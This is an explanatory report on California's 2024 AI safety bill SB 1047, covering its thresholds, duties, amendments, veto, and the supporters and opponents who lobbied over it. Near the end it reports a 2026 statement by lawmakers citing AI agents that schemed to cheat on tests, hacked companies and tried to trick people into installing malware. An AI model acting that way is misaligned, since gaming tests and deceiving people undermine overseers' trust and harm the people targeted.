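# The 2024 fight over California's SB 1047 and what it showed about AI risk coalitions

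## What SB 1047 would have required, and its path to the governor

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill about catastrophic risks from artificial intelligence. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote it. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to test them for dangerous abilities and write down how they planned to limit the danger. It would also have let the state's Attorney General sue developers who were careless. Both houses of the legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. A year later Newsom signed a different law on catastrophic AI risk, SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act.

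Most public statements about AI catastrophe before SB 1047 had few consequences for their signers. In May 2023, hundreds of executives and researchers signed a sentence that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but signing it committed them to nothing. SB 1047 had thresholds, duties and fines, so the positions that companies, scientists, investors and members of Congress took in letters for or against it are more informative. Someone could oppose the bill because they thought the danger was imaginary, or because they thought it was real but the bill was a bad answer to it. Readers need to know what the bill required to distinguish between these objections.

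### Which models and which harms

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), in the final "enrolled" version sent to the governor, placed its main duties on developers of "covered models". To be covered, a model had to be trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a hundred million billion billion), and that much computing had to cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training began. The developer estimated the cost itself, but the estimate had to be reasonable. The definition did not depend on where the company had its offices. In *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*, Senator Scott Wiener's office described systems of this size as substantially more powerful than any that existed in February 2024.

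The bill also counted a fine-tuned version of a covered model as a covered model if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Fine-tuning a model means training it further on additional data, which changes its weights, the numerical parameters that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. The rule mattered most for open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify, because the person fine-tuning them often has no connection to the original developer.

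From January 2027, California's Government Operations Agency would have reset both computing thresholds every year. It could not have changed the dollar figures, which would have been adjusted only for inflation. The bill therefore would not have covered a model that cost $50 million to train, however low the agency set the computing threshold.

The bill defined "critical harm" by a short list:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that causes mass casualties;
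- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where a model carries out the attack or gives precise instructions for it;
- the same scale of death or damage from a model that acts with little human oversight and does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it;
- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

The bill's list of harms did not include discrimination, privacy violations, deepfakes or lost jobs. The bill also left out harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. The word "ordinary" was a late and deliberate addition, as Nathan Calvin explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. Calvin was a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors (in California, a sponsor is an organisation that formally promotes a bill, not the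 legislator who writes it). His example was a model that combines obscure virology papers into a usable recipe for a bioweapon. Each paper may be public, but an ordinary person could not have combined them that way, so the resulting harm would count.

### What a developer had to do

Before first training a model, a developer had to secure it against theft and tampering, including by sophisticated and well-funded attackers, and build the ability to shut it down. The developer also had to write a safety and security protocol, which was a plan for testing whether the model could cause critical harm and for limiting that risk, including after other people modified the model. The protocol had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the company had followed it, and the company had to put senior staff in charge of compliance. The developer then had to publish the protocol, with redactions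 only for public safety, trade secrets or legally confidential information, and give the Attorney General the full version on request.

The standard behind these duties was "reasonable care". A developer would have had to take the precautions that a sensible developer would take against an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but not guarantee that its model was safe. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill cited a rule already in California's Civil Code that people are responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. Negligence law mostly examines a defendant's conduct after somebody is hurt, but SB 1047 would have required developers to publish their precautions in advance and have an auditor check them.

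In deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered the quality of its protocol, whether the developer had followed it, how it compared with those of companies with similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. None of these factors would have been conclusive. The comparison with other companies would have made a developer's defense stronger if it kept up with industry practice and weaker if it fell behind.

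Critics called the shutdown duty a "kill switch". The enrolled text defined a "full shutdown" as stopping the training of a covered model and stopping every copy or derivative controlled by the developer. The bill therefore did not require the developer of an open-weight model to be able to stop copies that other people had downloaded onto their own machines. Lawmakers took up open-source developers' concerns about shutdown in June, two months before the better-known August amendments, according to MultiState's *California Committee Advances Major AI Legislation But with Changes*.

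Before releasing the model, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and record the tests in enough detail for someone else to repeat them. The developer also had to take reasonable care to install safeguards and to make the model's actions traceable to it. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model, or use it internally for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance.

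Once the model was in use, a regular cycle of reporting began:

- Within 30 days of first use or release, and every year after that, the developer sent the Attorney General a statement of compliance with the signature of its chief technology officer or someone more senior.
- From 1 January 2026 it had to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted copy of the audit report. (The state's binding rules for such audits were not due until a year later.)
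- It had 72 hours to report a safety incident. Examples are the theft or escape of the model's weights, a critical failure of the controls on the model, or the model acting on its own when no user had asked it to. An incident counted only if it demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm.

The whistleblower rules were broader than the rest of the bill. They would have barred developers of covered models from preventing employees from telling the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner that the company was breaking the safety rules, or punishing them for doing so. Employees would also have been protected if they reported that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the model was too small to be covered and the employer had broken no law. Contractors and unpaid advisers working on these risks counted as employees. The company would also have had to run an anonymous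 internal channel for complaints and send monthly updates to the person who complained.

The bill would also have required companies that rent out large computing clusters to identify any customer using enough computing power to train a covered model, and to establish how the customer was paying and whether they meant to train such a model. The companies would have had to be able to shut down the machines that the customer was using. A cluster counted as large if it had a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second, enough to perform 10^26 operations in just under twelve days.

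### Enforcement, the board and CalCompute

SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General sue over breaches of its safety duties. If a violation caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the fine could reach 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30 per cent for any later violation. The Attorney General could also seek damages and punitive damages. Developers could not use contracts to shift this liability to customers.

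A developer that broke the rules without hurting or immediately endangering anyone would not have been fined for breaching its safety duties. The Attorney General could still have asked a court for an injunction, an order to do something or stop doing it, but Calvin pointed out that existing California law reserves injunctions for wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury. The final bill therefore kept some pre-harm enforcement (state action over inadequate precautions before any harm occurs) but limited it mostly to emergencies. Oddly, cloud operators and auditors had less protection than developers. A cloud operator that neglected its customer checks could have owed up to $50,000 for a first violation, even if no harm resulted.

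SB 1047 would have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models to approve the Government Operations Agency's thresholds, audit rules and safety guidance before they took effect. The governor would have appointed five members: one from the open-source community, one from the AI industry, and one expert each in weapons of mass destruction, AI safety and infrastructure cybersecurity. The Speaker of the Assembly would have appointed two academics, and the Senate Rules Committee the other two members. No member could have had a financial interest in a company the board regulated, so the industry seat could not have gone to anyone with a stake in the largest developers.

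The bill would also have set up a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public cloud computing cluster for researchers and smaller companies, to be housed within the University of California if possible. Even if the governor had signed the bill, planning would have started only once the legislature funded it in a budget. Under a final clause, the act would not have applied where federal law preempted (overrode) it, though there was no comprehensive federal AI law at the time.

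### Four developers

It helps to run some hypothetical companies through the rules as they would have stood before 2027.

Under SB 1047, a company that spent $150 million on computing for a training run above 10^26 operations would have had a covered model and would have had to meet all the requirements above, from the protocol to the yearly audit. If it broke the rules and someone was hurt, it could have been fined up to $15 million for the first violation and up to $45 million for later ones, plus damages.

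A company that spent $80 million training a model would have had no duties under the bill for that model, even if the training run exceeded 10^26 operations, because the bill covered only models that met both the cost and computing thresholds. As computing got cheaper, more models would have fallen below the cost threshold. A run that cost $110 million one year might cost $80 million the next.

A company that spends $2 million fine-tuning somebody else's covered model owes nothing either. It is far below the $10 million floor.

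A company that spends $12 million on fine-tuning passes the bill's dollar threshold, but the bill also requires at least 3 × 10^25 operations, a condition that short summaries tend to omit. If computing costs $100 million for 10^26 operations, as the main threshold implies, $12 million buys 1.2 × 10^25 operations. That is less than half of what is needed, so the company is not a "developer". It would become one, with the full set of duties, only if computing were at least 60 per cent cheaper.

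If the $12 million run fell below the computing threshold, its product would have been a "covered model derivative". The original developer would have remained responsible for it, and the developer's tests had to consider the risks from derivatives too. Read literally, the definition of a derivative includes fine-tuned copies only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, so the $2 million version would have been neither a covered model nor a derivative of one. This looks like a drafting error, because elsewhere the bill required the original developer's protocol to assess the risks of later modifications, which it defined to include fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards, with no minimum cost.

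### From an intent bill to a veto

Senator Scott Wiener first published the idea in September 2023 as SB 294, an "intent bill", which states what the legislature would like to do and serves to collect reactions before there is a full text. *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, from his office, outlined most of the later bill's structure: duties that depended on the amount of computing, safety testing, liability for foreseeable harm, identity checks by cloud companies, and CalCompute. Wiener argued that society had let social media spread without evaluating it first, and that repeating the mistake with AI would do far more harm.

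He introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. Its sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the youth organisation Encode Justice, and Economic Security California. Three Senate committees approved the bill with no votes against, and the full Senate passed it 32 to 1 on 21 May. It met more opposition in the Assembly, where one member of the Judiciary Committee voted against it on 2 July and the Appropriations Committee voted 11 to 3 in favour on 15 August. BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*, which reproduces the official history, lists the dates and committee votes.

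The Appropriations vote came with the amendments that people usually mean when they speak of the bill being watered down. The main ones were these:

| Subject | Before August | After August |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A new state office, the Frontier Model Division | No new division; the existing Government Operations Agency takes over its main tasks |
| Company's declaration that it complies | Certification under penalty of perjury | Statement of compliance, with no new criminal liability |
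| Legal standard | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care" |
| Fines before any harm | Possible for violations with no harm or imminent risk | Only for actual harm or an imminent threat; injunctions remain |
| Fine-tuning | No permanent dollar floor | No duties below $10 million, and no agency can change that |
| Protocols and audit reports | Full copies to the Frontier Model Division | Redacted copies to the public; the Attorney General can demand full ones |

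Calvin's overview is the fullest account of these changes. He worked for a sponsor of the bill and presented them as friendly improvements, but the enrolled text confirms the substance of his account, and Tech Policy Press listed the same main concessions. The subtlest change replaced "reasonable assurance," which concerns whether the developer can be confident that its model will not do terrible things, with "reasonable care," which concerns the developer's conduct. Calvin explained that models behave in unexpected ways and nobody can foresee every harm.

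The amendments did water down the fines and the perjury clause, but that description is less fair to the package as a whole, which also added requirements. It created a duty to publish protocols and audit reports, replaced the state's guidance for auditors with binding rules, and let the Attorney General fine auditors who knowingly misreport. Wiener said the changes took account of concerns from the AI company Anthropic, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024).

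All this makes the bill harder to use as a record of opinion, because the date of a letter about it matters almost as much as who signed it. The legislature printed ten amended versions between February and the end of August. The criticism that SB 1047 threatened developers with perjury was accurate in June but no longer accurate in September.

The revised text entered the bill on 19 August, and a last round of edits followed on 22 August. The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August by 48 votes to 16, and the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024) lists the votes by name. Because the Assembly had changed the bill, the Senate had to vote again, and it agreed on 29 August by 30 to 9, a noticeably narrower margin than in May. Two sources give differing totals for the Assembly vote. The Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024) has 41 to 9, and *Senator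 Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, has 49 to 15. These probably come from counts taken before the tally was final, so the official figures should take precedence.

The bill reached Newsom's desk on 9 September. He vetoed it on 29 September, objecting mainly that it sorted models by size and cost without considering how risky their uses were. The legislature did not override the veto by the 30 November deadline.

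## Who supported the bill and why

The people who wanted Newsom to sign SB 1047 had little else in common. They included the two most cited researchers in AI, the screen actors' union, a national women's organisation, a parents' group, and more than a hundred current and former employees of leading AI companies. Many of them gave their reasons in letters. The researchers and employees mostly feared a catastrophe, while many of their allies complained more broadly that technology companies aren't accountable to anyone.

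### The researchers

On 7 August 2024 four professors wrote to Newsom and the leaders of both houses of the legislature in support of SB 1047. Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto have both won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Stuart Russell of UC Berkeley wrote the standard textbook on AI. Lawrence Lessig, a law professor at Harvard, founded Creative Commons, which promotes the free sharing of creative work, so opponents could not easily cast him as an enemy of open technology. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) set out most of the argument that other supporters later used.

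The professors argued that people could misuse the next generation of models to attack critical infrastructure or develop weapons, and that the risk would grow as companies built agents that act without human direction. They admitted that nobody knew the exact nature or timing of these risks, but they thought them likely enough to justify safety testing and saw a real possibility that some would arrive within years rather than decades. They gave no probabilities and described no experiments, so this part of their case depends heavily on trust in their judgment. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Senator Scott Wiener's office tried to show that other researchers shared their concern. It cited a survey in which 70 per cent of AI researchers wanted safety to have a higher priority and 73 per cent had "substantial" or "extreme" concern about AI falling into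 the hands of dangerous groups. Neither figure is about SB 1047, and a researcher could give both answers and still think the bill a poor remedy.

Companies could in principle deal with the danger themselves, but the professors doubted that they would, because they had such large financial reasons not to. Bengio told TIME that he did not expect companies to solve these problems while racing each other for market share and profit. This concern applies even if everyone at an AI company wants to prevent a disaster. A developer that delays a release to run more tests bears the full cost of the delay, while a cyberattack or an epidemic would mostly harm other people. If a competitor skips the tests, the careful company may also lose customers. The professors' own example was Boeing, where they blamed horrific results on regulators who had relaxed their rules and let the company regulate itself.

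The leading companies had already promised the White House, and governments at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, that they would take many of the precautions in the bill. Supporters constantly cited these promises because they suggested that the bill's tests were feasible, since companies do not usually promise what they cannot do, and because they made the bill look like a small step. Bengio (2024), in the Fortune article *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*, added that turning voluntary commitments into legal ones would "level the competitive playing field". Companies that kept their promises would no longer have to compete with companies that had quietly broken theirs.

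Supporters argued that SB 1047 would be useful even if it only required companies to do what they already did, because nobody outside the companies could check whether they were doing it, or do much about it if they were not. The bill would have made companies publish their protocols and given the Attorney General requirements to enforce.

The professors also stressed how much the bill left out. Developers would not have needed a license or other government permission to train or release a model, and they would have assessed their own risks. The bill also did not impose strict liability, which would have made developers liable for a catastrophe even if they had taken every sensible precaution. The professors complained that sandwich shops and hairdressers faced more regulation than AI systems that could cause a catastrophe. The professors would have preferred a federal law, but Congress was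 gridlocked, and the Supreme Court had just weakened federal agencies by ending "Chevron deference", under which courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. That left the states, and California had acted first before on green energy and consumer privacy.

The letter is weakest where it responds to some investors' claim that the bill's harms were science fiction. The professors replied that if so, companies should have no objection to being accountable for preventing them. But a company that thinks a harm is imaginary can still object to paying for audits, documenting tests and arguing with the state about whether its precautions were reasonable, because it would have to do these things even if the harm never occurred. A better reply is the argument about uncertainty, that being unprepared for a real danger is far worse than preparing for one that never comes. That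 argument only works if preparing is a fairly small burden, which is probably why supporters so often called the bill "light touch".

Bengio wrote his Fortune article in reply to Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had attacked the bill in the same magazine. Wiener's office helped arrange the article's publication. Bengio said he had supported open source all his life but did not think it was always good. He gave the example of an open model that people were using to generate child pornography on a massive scale. The developer's terms of use forbade this, but the developer could not take the model back once it was released. He thought a democratic process, rather than the most reckless company, should decide how much risk was acceptable in such releases.

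Both documents predate the final bill. The professors wrote eight days before the August amendments, and Bengio's article appeared on the morning of 15 August, when he still hoped for "additional key amendments" that would meet industry's concerns. Hinton's statement, which Wiener's office quoted in its press releases, asked for "legislation with real teeth", and the amendments weakened enforcement somewhat by limiting fines. The supporters still backed the bill. Hinton signed another statement for it in September, and Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) reports that Lessig and other academics also backed the amended version, calling it a "solid step forward" that did not address every risk.

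The four were not attached to SB 1047's design either. All of them later signed an open letter for SB 813, another California bill on AI safety. In the letter, *The Merits of SB 813*, Hinton, Bengio and colleagues called that bill the best-designed model yet, implicitly ranking it above SB 1047.

(A third famous name sometimes appears on lists of supporters by mistake. The Verge's *Actors union and women's groups push Gavin Newsom to sign AI safety* (2024) has Wiener citing an endorsement from Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. LeCun was a vocal opponent, as TIME had reported in August.)

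### The employees

On 9 September, the day the bill reached Newsom's desk, current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI published a joint statement supporting it. Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* reports 113 signers and Axios reports around 120, perhaps because people kept adding their names.

At least 37 of the signers were working at the time for companies that opposed the bill: 19 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and three at Meta, according to figures Tech.co took from The San Francisco Standard. Those figures leave out current staff at Anthropic and xAI, such as Chris Olah, one of Anthropic's founders, and Rob Keele, the head of legal at xAI (whose owner, Elon Musk, also backed the bill). Some people signed anonymously, but Tech.co doesn't give a number. The former employees who signed included Hinton, who had worked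 at Google, and Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's team for controlling AI systems smarter than people.

The signers believed that the most powerful models "may soon pose severe risks", such as wider access to biological weapons and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They thought it feasible for companies to test for such harms and put reasonable safeguards in place, and they called the bill a meaningful step forward. Their view on feasibility should count for a good deal, since several of them worked as safety researchers.

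The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) published a favorable analysis of SB 1047 in June, but its staff worried about models that other people modify. The fine-tuning threshold left the original developer responsible for changes that used up to nearly a third of the computing needed to train a covered model. OpenAI had reported that its models began to behave differently after fine-tuning on only 50 to 100 examples. The staff estimated that this was about 200,000 tokens (fragments of words), compared with the 13 trillion on which GPT-4 was trained, according to leaked specifications. They were not sure that any developer could guarantee safety over such a range. The August switch to "reasonable care" eased this problem, but a developer would still have had to test for what other people might do to its model, and there was no settled method for that.

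The number of signatories to the employees' statement shows little about opinion inside the companies. The 19 from Google DeepMind, 15 from OpenAI and three from Meta are small fractions of the staff at those companies. But the others' silence is a poor guide to what they thought, because opposing an employer in public is risky. OpenAI had until recently tied departing employees' vested equity to a lifelong promise not to disparage the company, and it backed down only after a public outcry. The statement does show that fear of these harms was not confined to outsiders who misunderstood the technology.

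William Saunders, formerly on OpenAI's technical staff, and Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly on its policy staff, were blunter. On 23 August, in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers on SB1047*, Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024) told the governor and legislative leaders that they had joined the company to make its systems safe and had resigned because they no longer trusted it to develop them safely, honestly and responsibly. They were "disappointed but not surprised" that OpenAI was lobbying against the bill.

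The former OpenAI employees said the company had made them sign away the right to criticise it or lose millions of dollars in equity. They also said it had released GPT-4 in India in breach of its own safety procedures, claimed strict internal security despite a major breach, and fired a colleague partly for raising security concerns. They conceded that none of this had caused a catastrophe, but said this was because nobody had yet built a truly dangerous system. These complaints come from people who had fallen out with their employer, and they bear more on the company's conduct than on how dangerous AI is. They do support the claim about incentives, because if OpenAI broke its own rules when the stakes were low, its voluntary commitments would offer little protection against more dangerous systems.

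Saunders and Kokotajlo also answered OpenAI's objections. OpenAI argued that Congress should act instead, but the two replied that congressional leaders had said they would not pass meaningful AI rules, and that federal law could override California's if they ever did. They dismissed the warning that developers would leave the state, because OpenAI had said the same about the European Union's AI Act and had stayed, and because moving would not help a company that still did business in California. They criticized Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, most harshly, because he had asked Congress to regulate AI and was now fighting a bill that mostly restated his company's own promises. They questioned how strong those promises were if OpenAI would not accept them as law.

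Apart from published protocols, the two most wanted protection for people like themselves. If a developer does something seriously unsafe, its employees will know first, and a company that can silence them can hide the danger from everyone else. The large companies hardly contested this part of the bill. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) found that Meta, Microsoft and Google had said little about the whistleblower rules, even in their long letters to lawmakers. OpenAI responded with an earlier statement that its policy already protected employees.

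### Sponsors, unions, parents and actors

In June the bill still had little support from outside the AI field. The Assembly committee's analysis lists 39 organisations registered in favour, including the three sponsors. Many were AI safety groups, including student clubs at Harvard and MIT, or small technology firms. Only a few had no obvious connection to AI, among them the California council of the Service Employees International Union (SEIU) and the Latino Community Foundation. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, offered support only if lawmakers amended the bill.

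The list of supporters looked very different by the time of the veto. In *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action claimed the support of more than 70 academics, more than 100 youth leaders, over 180 artists, and unions for grocery workers, ironworkers and actors. Over 4,000 people had called the governor's office in September, and more than 7,000 had signed a petition. These totals come from the bill's sponsors, who wanted the coalition to look as broad as possible.

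The sponsors had different goals. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the lobbying arm of a group that AI researcher Dan Hendrycks founded to reduce the risk of catastrophe. It told the Assembly committee that without a sensible framework, Californians' safety and the nation's security could suffer. Hendrycks also hoped other states would copy the law. He told The Verge that this could be Newsom's "Pat Brown moment", referring to the governor who signed a pioneering law on car exhaust in 1966.

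Encode Justice, which teenagers founded to give young people a say over AI, shared the concern about catastrophe but framed it as a matter of fairness between generations. After the veto, its vice president, Sunny Gandhi, said that young people would live with the consequences of "what gets broken along the way".

Economic Security California is closer to an ordinary progressive pressure group. Its director, Teri Olle, blamed the veto on the "enduring power and influence" of a rich industry that wanted to avoid regulation. Scott Alexander wrote on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that the group came up with CalCompute, the public computing cluster, and that somebody then struck a deal to combine it with the AI safety proposals in one bill. If he is right, the coalition began as a bargain between people who feared powerful AI and people who wanted the public to have more access to it.

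Among the bill's allies, SAG-AFTRA, the union of screen actors and performers, represented the people AI had hurt most directly. Its 160,000 members had been on strike in 2023, partly over studios using AI to copy them. The union's letter to Newsom cited deepfake pornography and the theft of performers' likenesses. SB 1047 would have done nothing about either, and the union knew this because it was backing separate bills on digital replicas. It praised SB 1047 for its tests and safeguards against cyberattacks and bioweapons. It argued, roughly, that performers had already seen what careless AI does to people and did not want to see it on a larger scale. In *Hollywood is coming out in force for California's AI safety bill*, The Verge reported that the union had never before backed an AI bill outside its own industry.

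The National Organization for Women (NOW), which has about 500,000 members, relied on the experts' warnings and argued that the harms would fall hardest on vulnerable groups, including women. Its president, Christian Nunes, told The Verge that she saw the bill as part of a wider effort to hold big tech companies accountable. Fund Her, which raises money for progressive women candidates, warned that it would be too late for guardrails once companies had built an AI that thinks independently.

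Fund Her also compared AI to social media, as Wiener had done when he first floated the bill, and the comparison mattered most to parents. ParentsTogether Action (2024), which represents more than three million families, wrote to Newsom on 17 September that parents were always "playing catch up" with threats to their children, from social media to guns, and that AI was a rare chance to get ahead of one. The group wanted safety tests, whistleblower protections and public investment in AI research. It did not claim to know how likely a catastrophe was, and relied on the many experts who were worried.

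A week later, more than 125 entertainers, including Mark Hamill, Jane Fonda, J.J. Abrams and Shonda Rhimes, published a letter of their own. Los Angeles Times' *Mark Hamill, Jane Fonda, J.J. Abrams urge Gov. Newsom to sign AI* (2024) quotes them as saying that grave threats from AI "used to be the stuff of science fiction, but not anymore". They thanked Newsom for two bills he had just signed to protect performers from digital copies, and said SB 1047 was "about protecting everyone". They also reminded him that they had voted for him and asked him to stand up for more than "a few Silicon Valley giants".

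Catastrophe and corporate accountability both appear throughout these letters, often in the same paragraph. Jobs barely come up, which is a little surprising in a coalition with so many unions, though the bill contained nothing about employment. SAG-AFTRA came closest to raising the issue when it complained about stolen likenesses. SEIU's reasons are less clear, because the committee's register records only that it supported the bill. It may have been concerned about jobs, or it may simply have disliked unregulated employers.

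### Doubts about the supporters

Some critics thought the supporters on this list were a small movement, effective altruism, and allies it had recruited. Effective altruism is a philanthropic movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, and many of its members rank AI catastrophe among the world's most urgent problems. The movement did have links to the bill. Alexander, who writes from the movement's side, says that his former girlfriend explained AI risk to Wiener some months before the bill existed. Wiener also went to "A.I. salons" in San Francisco where young researchers and activists argued about the subject. Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest funder, had given the Center for AI Safety millions of dollars. The Effective Altruism Forum carried a post titled *Californians, tell your reps to vote yes on SB 1047*.

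Critics singled out Hendrycks, who advised Musk's xAI on safety. They called his equity in an AI company a conflict of interest, and he gave it away. Alexander values the equity at about $20 million. Alexander relied on anonymous sources among the bill's supporters, so his account is friendly to them, but he acknowledges the effective altruism movement's role. His main correction is that Economic Security California had nothing to do with the movement.

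The links explain how the bill got started and why it dealt with catastrophe rather than, say, discrimination. They are less useful for judging the bill, because who paid the people who proposed it does not affect whether a $100 million threshold is sensible or whether a developer can test for bioweapons. By September, much of the support also came from organisations with millions of members and no stake in the movement's philosophy.

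Dean Ball, a policy writer otherwise fairly sympathetic to the AI safety movement, thought this breadth was a problem. In a passage Alexander quotes, Ball complained that Encode Justice had recruited more than a hundred actors who knew little about catastrophic risk and simply disliked AI. He said some of them did not believe in the danger. He feared that AI safety would turn into a general campaign against technology.

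Ball had some evidence. The comedian Adam Conover, in a video supporting the bill, dismissed much of the talk about a robot uprising as "fluff and BS and marketing", though he added that the billionaires running the industry were causing real risks. Alexander himself thought SAG-AFTRA's first letter read as if the union would support almost any bill against AI. But Ball's description does not fit everyone. A person in touch with the celebrities told The Verge that one of the signers had written the entertainers' letter and that many had read the whole bill. The actor Sean Astin also sent Newsom a detailed letter. Conover's position is coherent too, since someone who expects no uprising can still want companies to test their products and let employees speak.

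The more serious doubt was about the harms, because nobody had used an AI model to kill large numbers of people and the models the bill was meant for did not exist when Wiener introduced it. Two weeks before his veto, Newsom asked in public which of AI's risks were "demonstrable" and which were "hypothetical", and said he could not solve for everything. Supporters agreed that the harms had not happened yet but argued that this was no reason to wait. The Assembly committee's staff quoted a think tank, the Center for a New American Security, which argued that because AI spreads quickly and legislatures move slowly, regulation after the first concrete disaster would almost certainly come too late.

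By itself, that argument would justify a law against any imaginable disaster, so it needs some evidence that this one is becoming more likely. In 2024 supporters had mainly expert opinion to offer, but they have more evidence now. In 2025 Senator Scott Wiener's office publicised a report by an expert group that Newsom had convened after the veto. The group found "concerning capability jumps across threat categories" in the AI companies' own reporting. In September 2026 Wiener and two other state lawmakers pointed to AI agents that had schemed to cheat on tests, hacked real companies and tried to trick people into installing malicious software. They called these incidents a warning shot in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), which the New York State Assembly published. Breaking into a company is far less serious than causing mass casualties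 or $500 million of damage. But it is a smaller-scale example of the kind of autonomous crime that investors were calling science fiction in 2024 and that the bill's definition of critical harm described.

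## Investors and startups against the bill

Most AI startups would never have trained a model large enough for SB 1047 to cover, yet their investors were among the bill's strongest opponents. Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm, managed investments in nearly 100 companies that develop AI. Y Combinator funds and coaches startups in their first months. Both firms campaigned against the bill in June 2024, and Scott Wiener answered them in a public letter on 1 July. On 2 August, a16z replied with 14 pages of legal argument. Two weeks later, lawmakers changed several of the disputed provisions.

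### The case against regulating developers

Anjney Midha, a general partner at a16z, explained the firm's thinking in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* (2024), an interview the firm published on 19 June. He saw AI models as neutral tools, like databases. He said criminals might use them to work faster, but that phishing, deepfakes and misinformation were old forms of attack. He considered it highly unlikely that a model would go rogue and produce weapons of mass destruction. He opposed any liability for making a model, and wanted the state instead to invest in AI for defence and pursue the people who misuse models. He compared SB 1047 to holding carmakers liable for accidents in cars that drivers had modified.

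The firm later added that a law aimed at AI would bring little extra benefit because federal law already bans making biological weapons and launching large cyberattacks. But those laws punish the attacker and do little to make developers check whether their models would help one. The threat of prison may also do little to deter somebody planning mass murder, and if a model did the damage on its own, there might be no attacker to charge. Midha's position makes much more sense if one shares his view that these disasters are science fiction, because then even a light duty on developers would achieve nothing.

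Y Combinator sent its letter to Ash Kalra and Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the Assembly's judiciary and privacy committees, according to Politico's newsletter *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024). About 140 startups signed it. ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation* summarised their four complaints: developers should not answer for other people's misuse, the computing threshold would go out of date, the "kill switch" could amount to a ban on open-source AI, and the wording was so vague that judges could read it however they liked.

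Investors worried most about the cost of complying. A large company already employs lawyers who can write a safety protocol and deal with auditors, while a small one has to hire them with money it would rather spend on computing. For this reason, Midha called the bill a "regressive tax" on innovation. The National Venture Capital Association (NVCA, 2024) pointed out in a 6 August letter to the Assembly Appropriations Committee that more than 4,200 California AI startups had raised money since 2020. But few of those companies were close to spending $100 million on computing for one model.

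### Prison, proof, open source and relocation

In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024), Wiener accused the two firms of frightening founders with things that were not in the bill. He was mostly right, but some of the firms' claims had been closer to the truth a few weeks earlier.

The startups' warning that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software" was false. The startups were probably working from the text of 5 June, since the next version appeared on 20 June, one day before Politico reported on their letter. That text required companies to certify under penalty of perjury that they were complying. But perjury means swearing to something you know is false, and a developer who honestly fails to foresee a misuse has not done that. The text also excused good-faith errors about whether a model qualified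 for an exemption, provided that the company reported the mistake and stopped running the model until it complied.

Midha said developers would have to "prove" that their models could not possibly be used for anything hazardous. The bill's text at the time asked for "reasonable assurance" and added that this did not mean full or practical certainty. The journalist Garrison Lovely, who co-wrote *Lies and deception*, a critique of a16z's campaign, called Midha's claim one of the campaign's two dominant falsehoods. Lovely also wrote, not quite accurately, that the bill had "only ever" asked for reasonable assurance. Until 5 June, a developer that wanted an exemption had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had a hazardous capability, a standard still short of proof but closer to what Midha described.

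Midha seems to have been criticizing the version of the bill that the Senate passed in May. He also predicted that the computing threshold would soon cover many more models, because better algorithms would let developers match a 10^26-operation model with far less computing. But a fixed threshold would exclude those more efficient models. His prediction would have been reasonable under a clause in the Senate's version that also covered models expected to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations. Lawmakers deleted that clause on 5 June, two weeks before he published.

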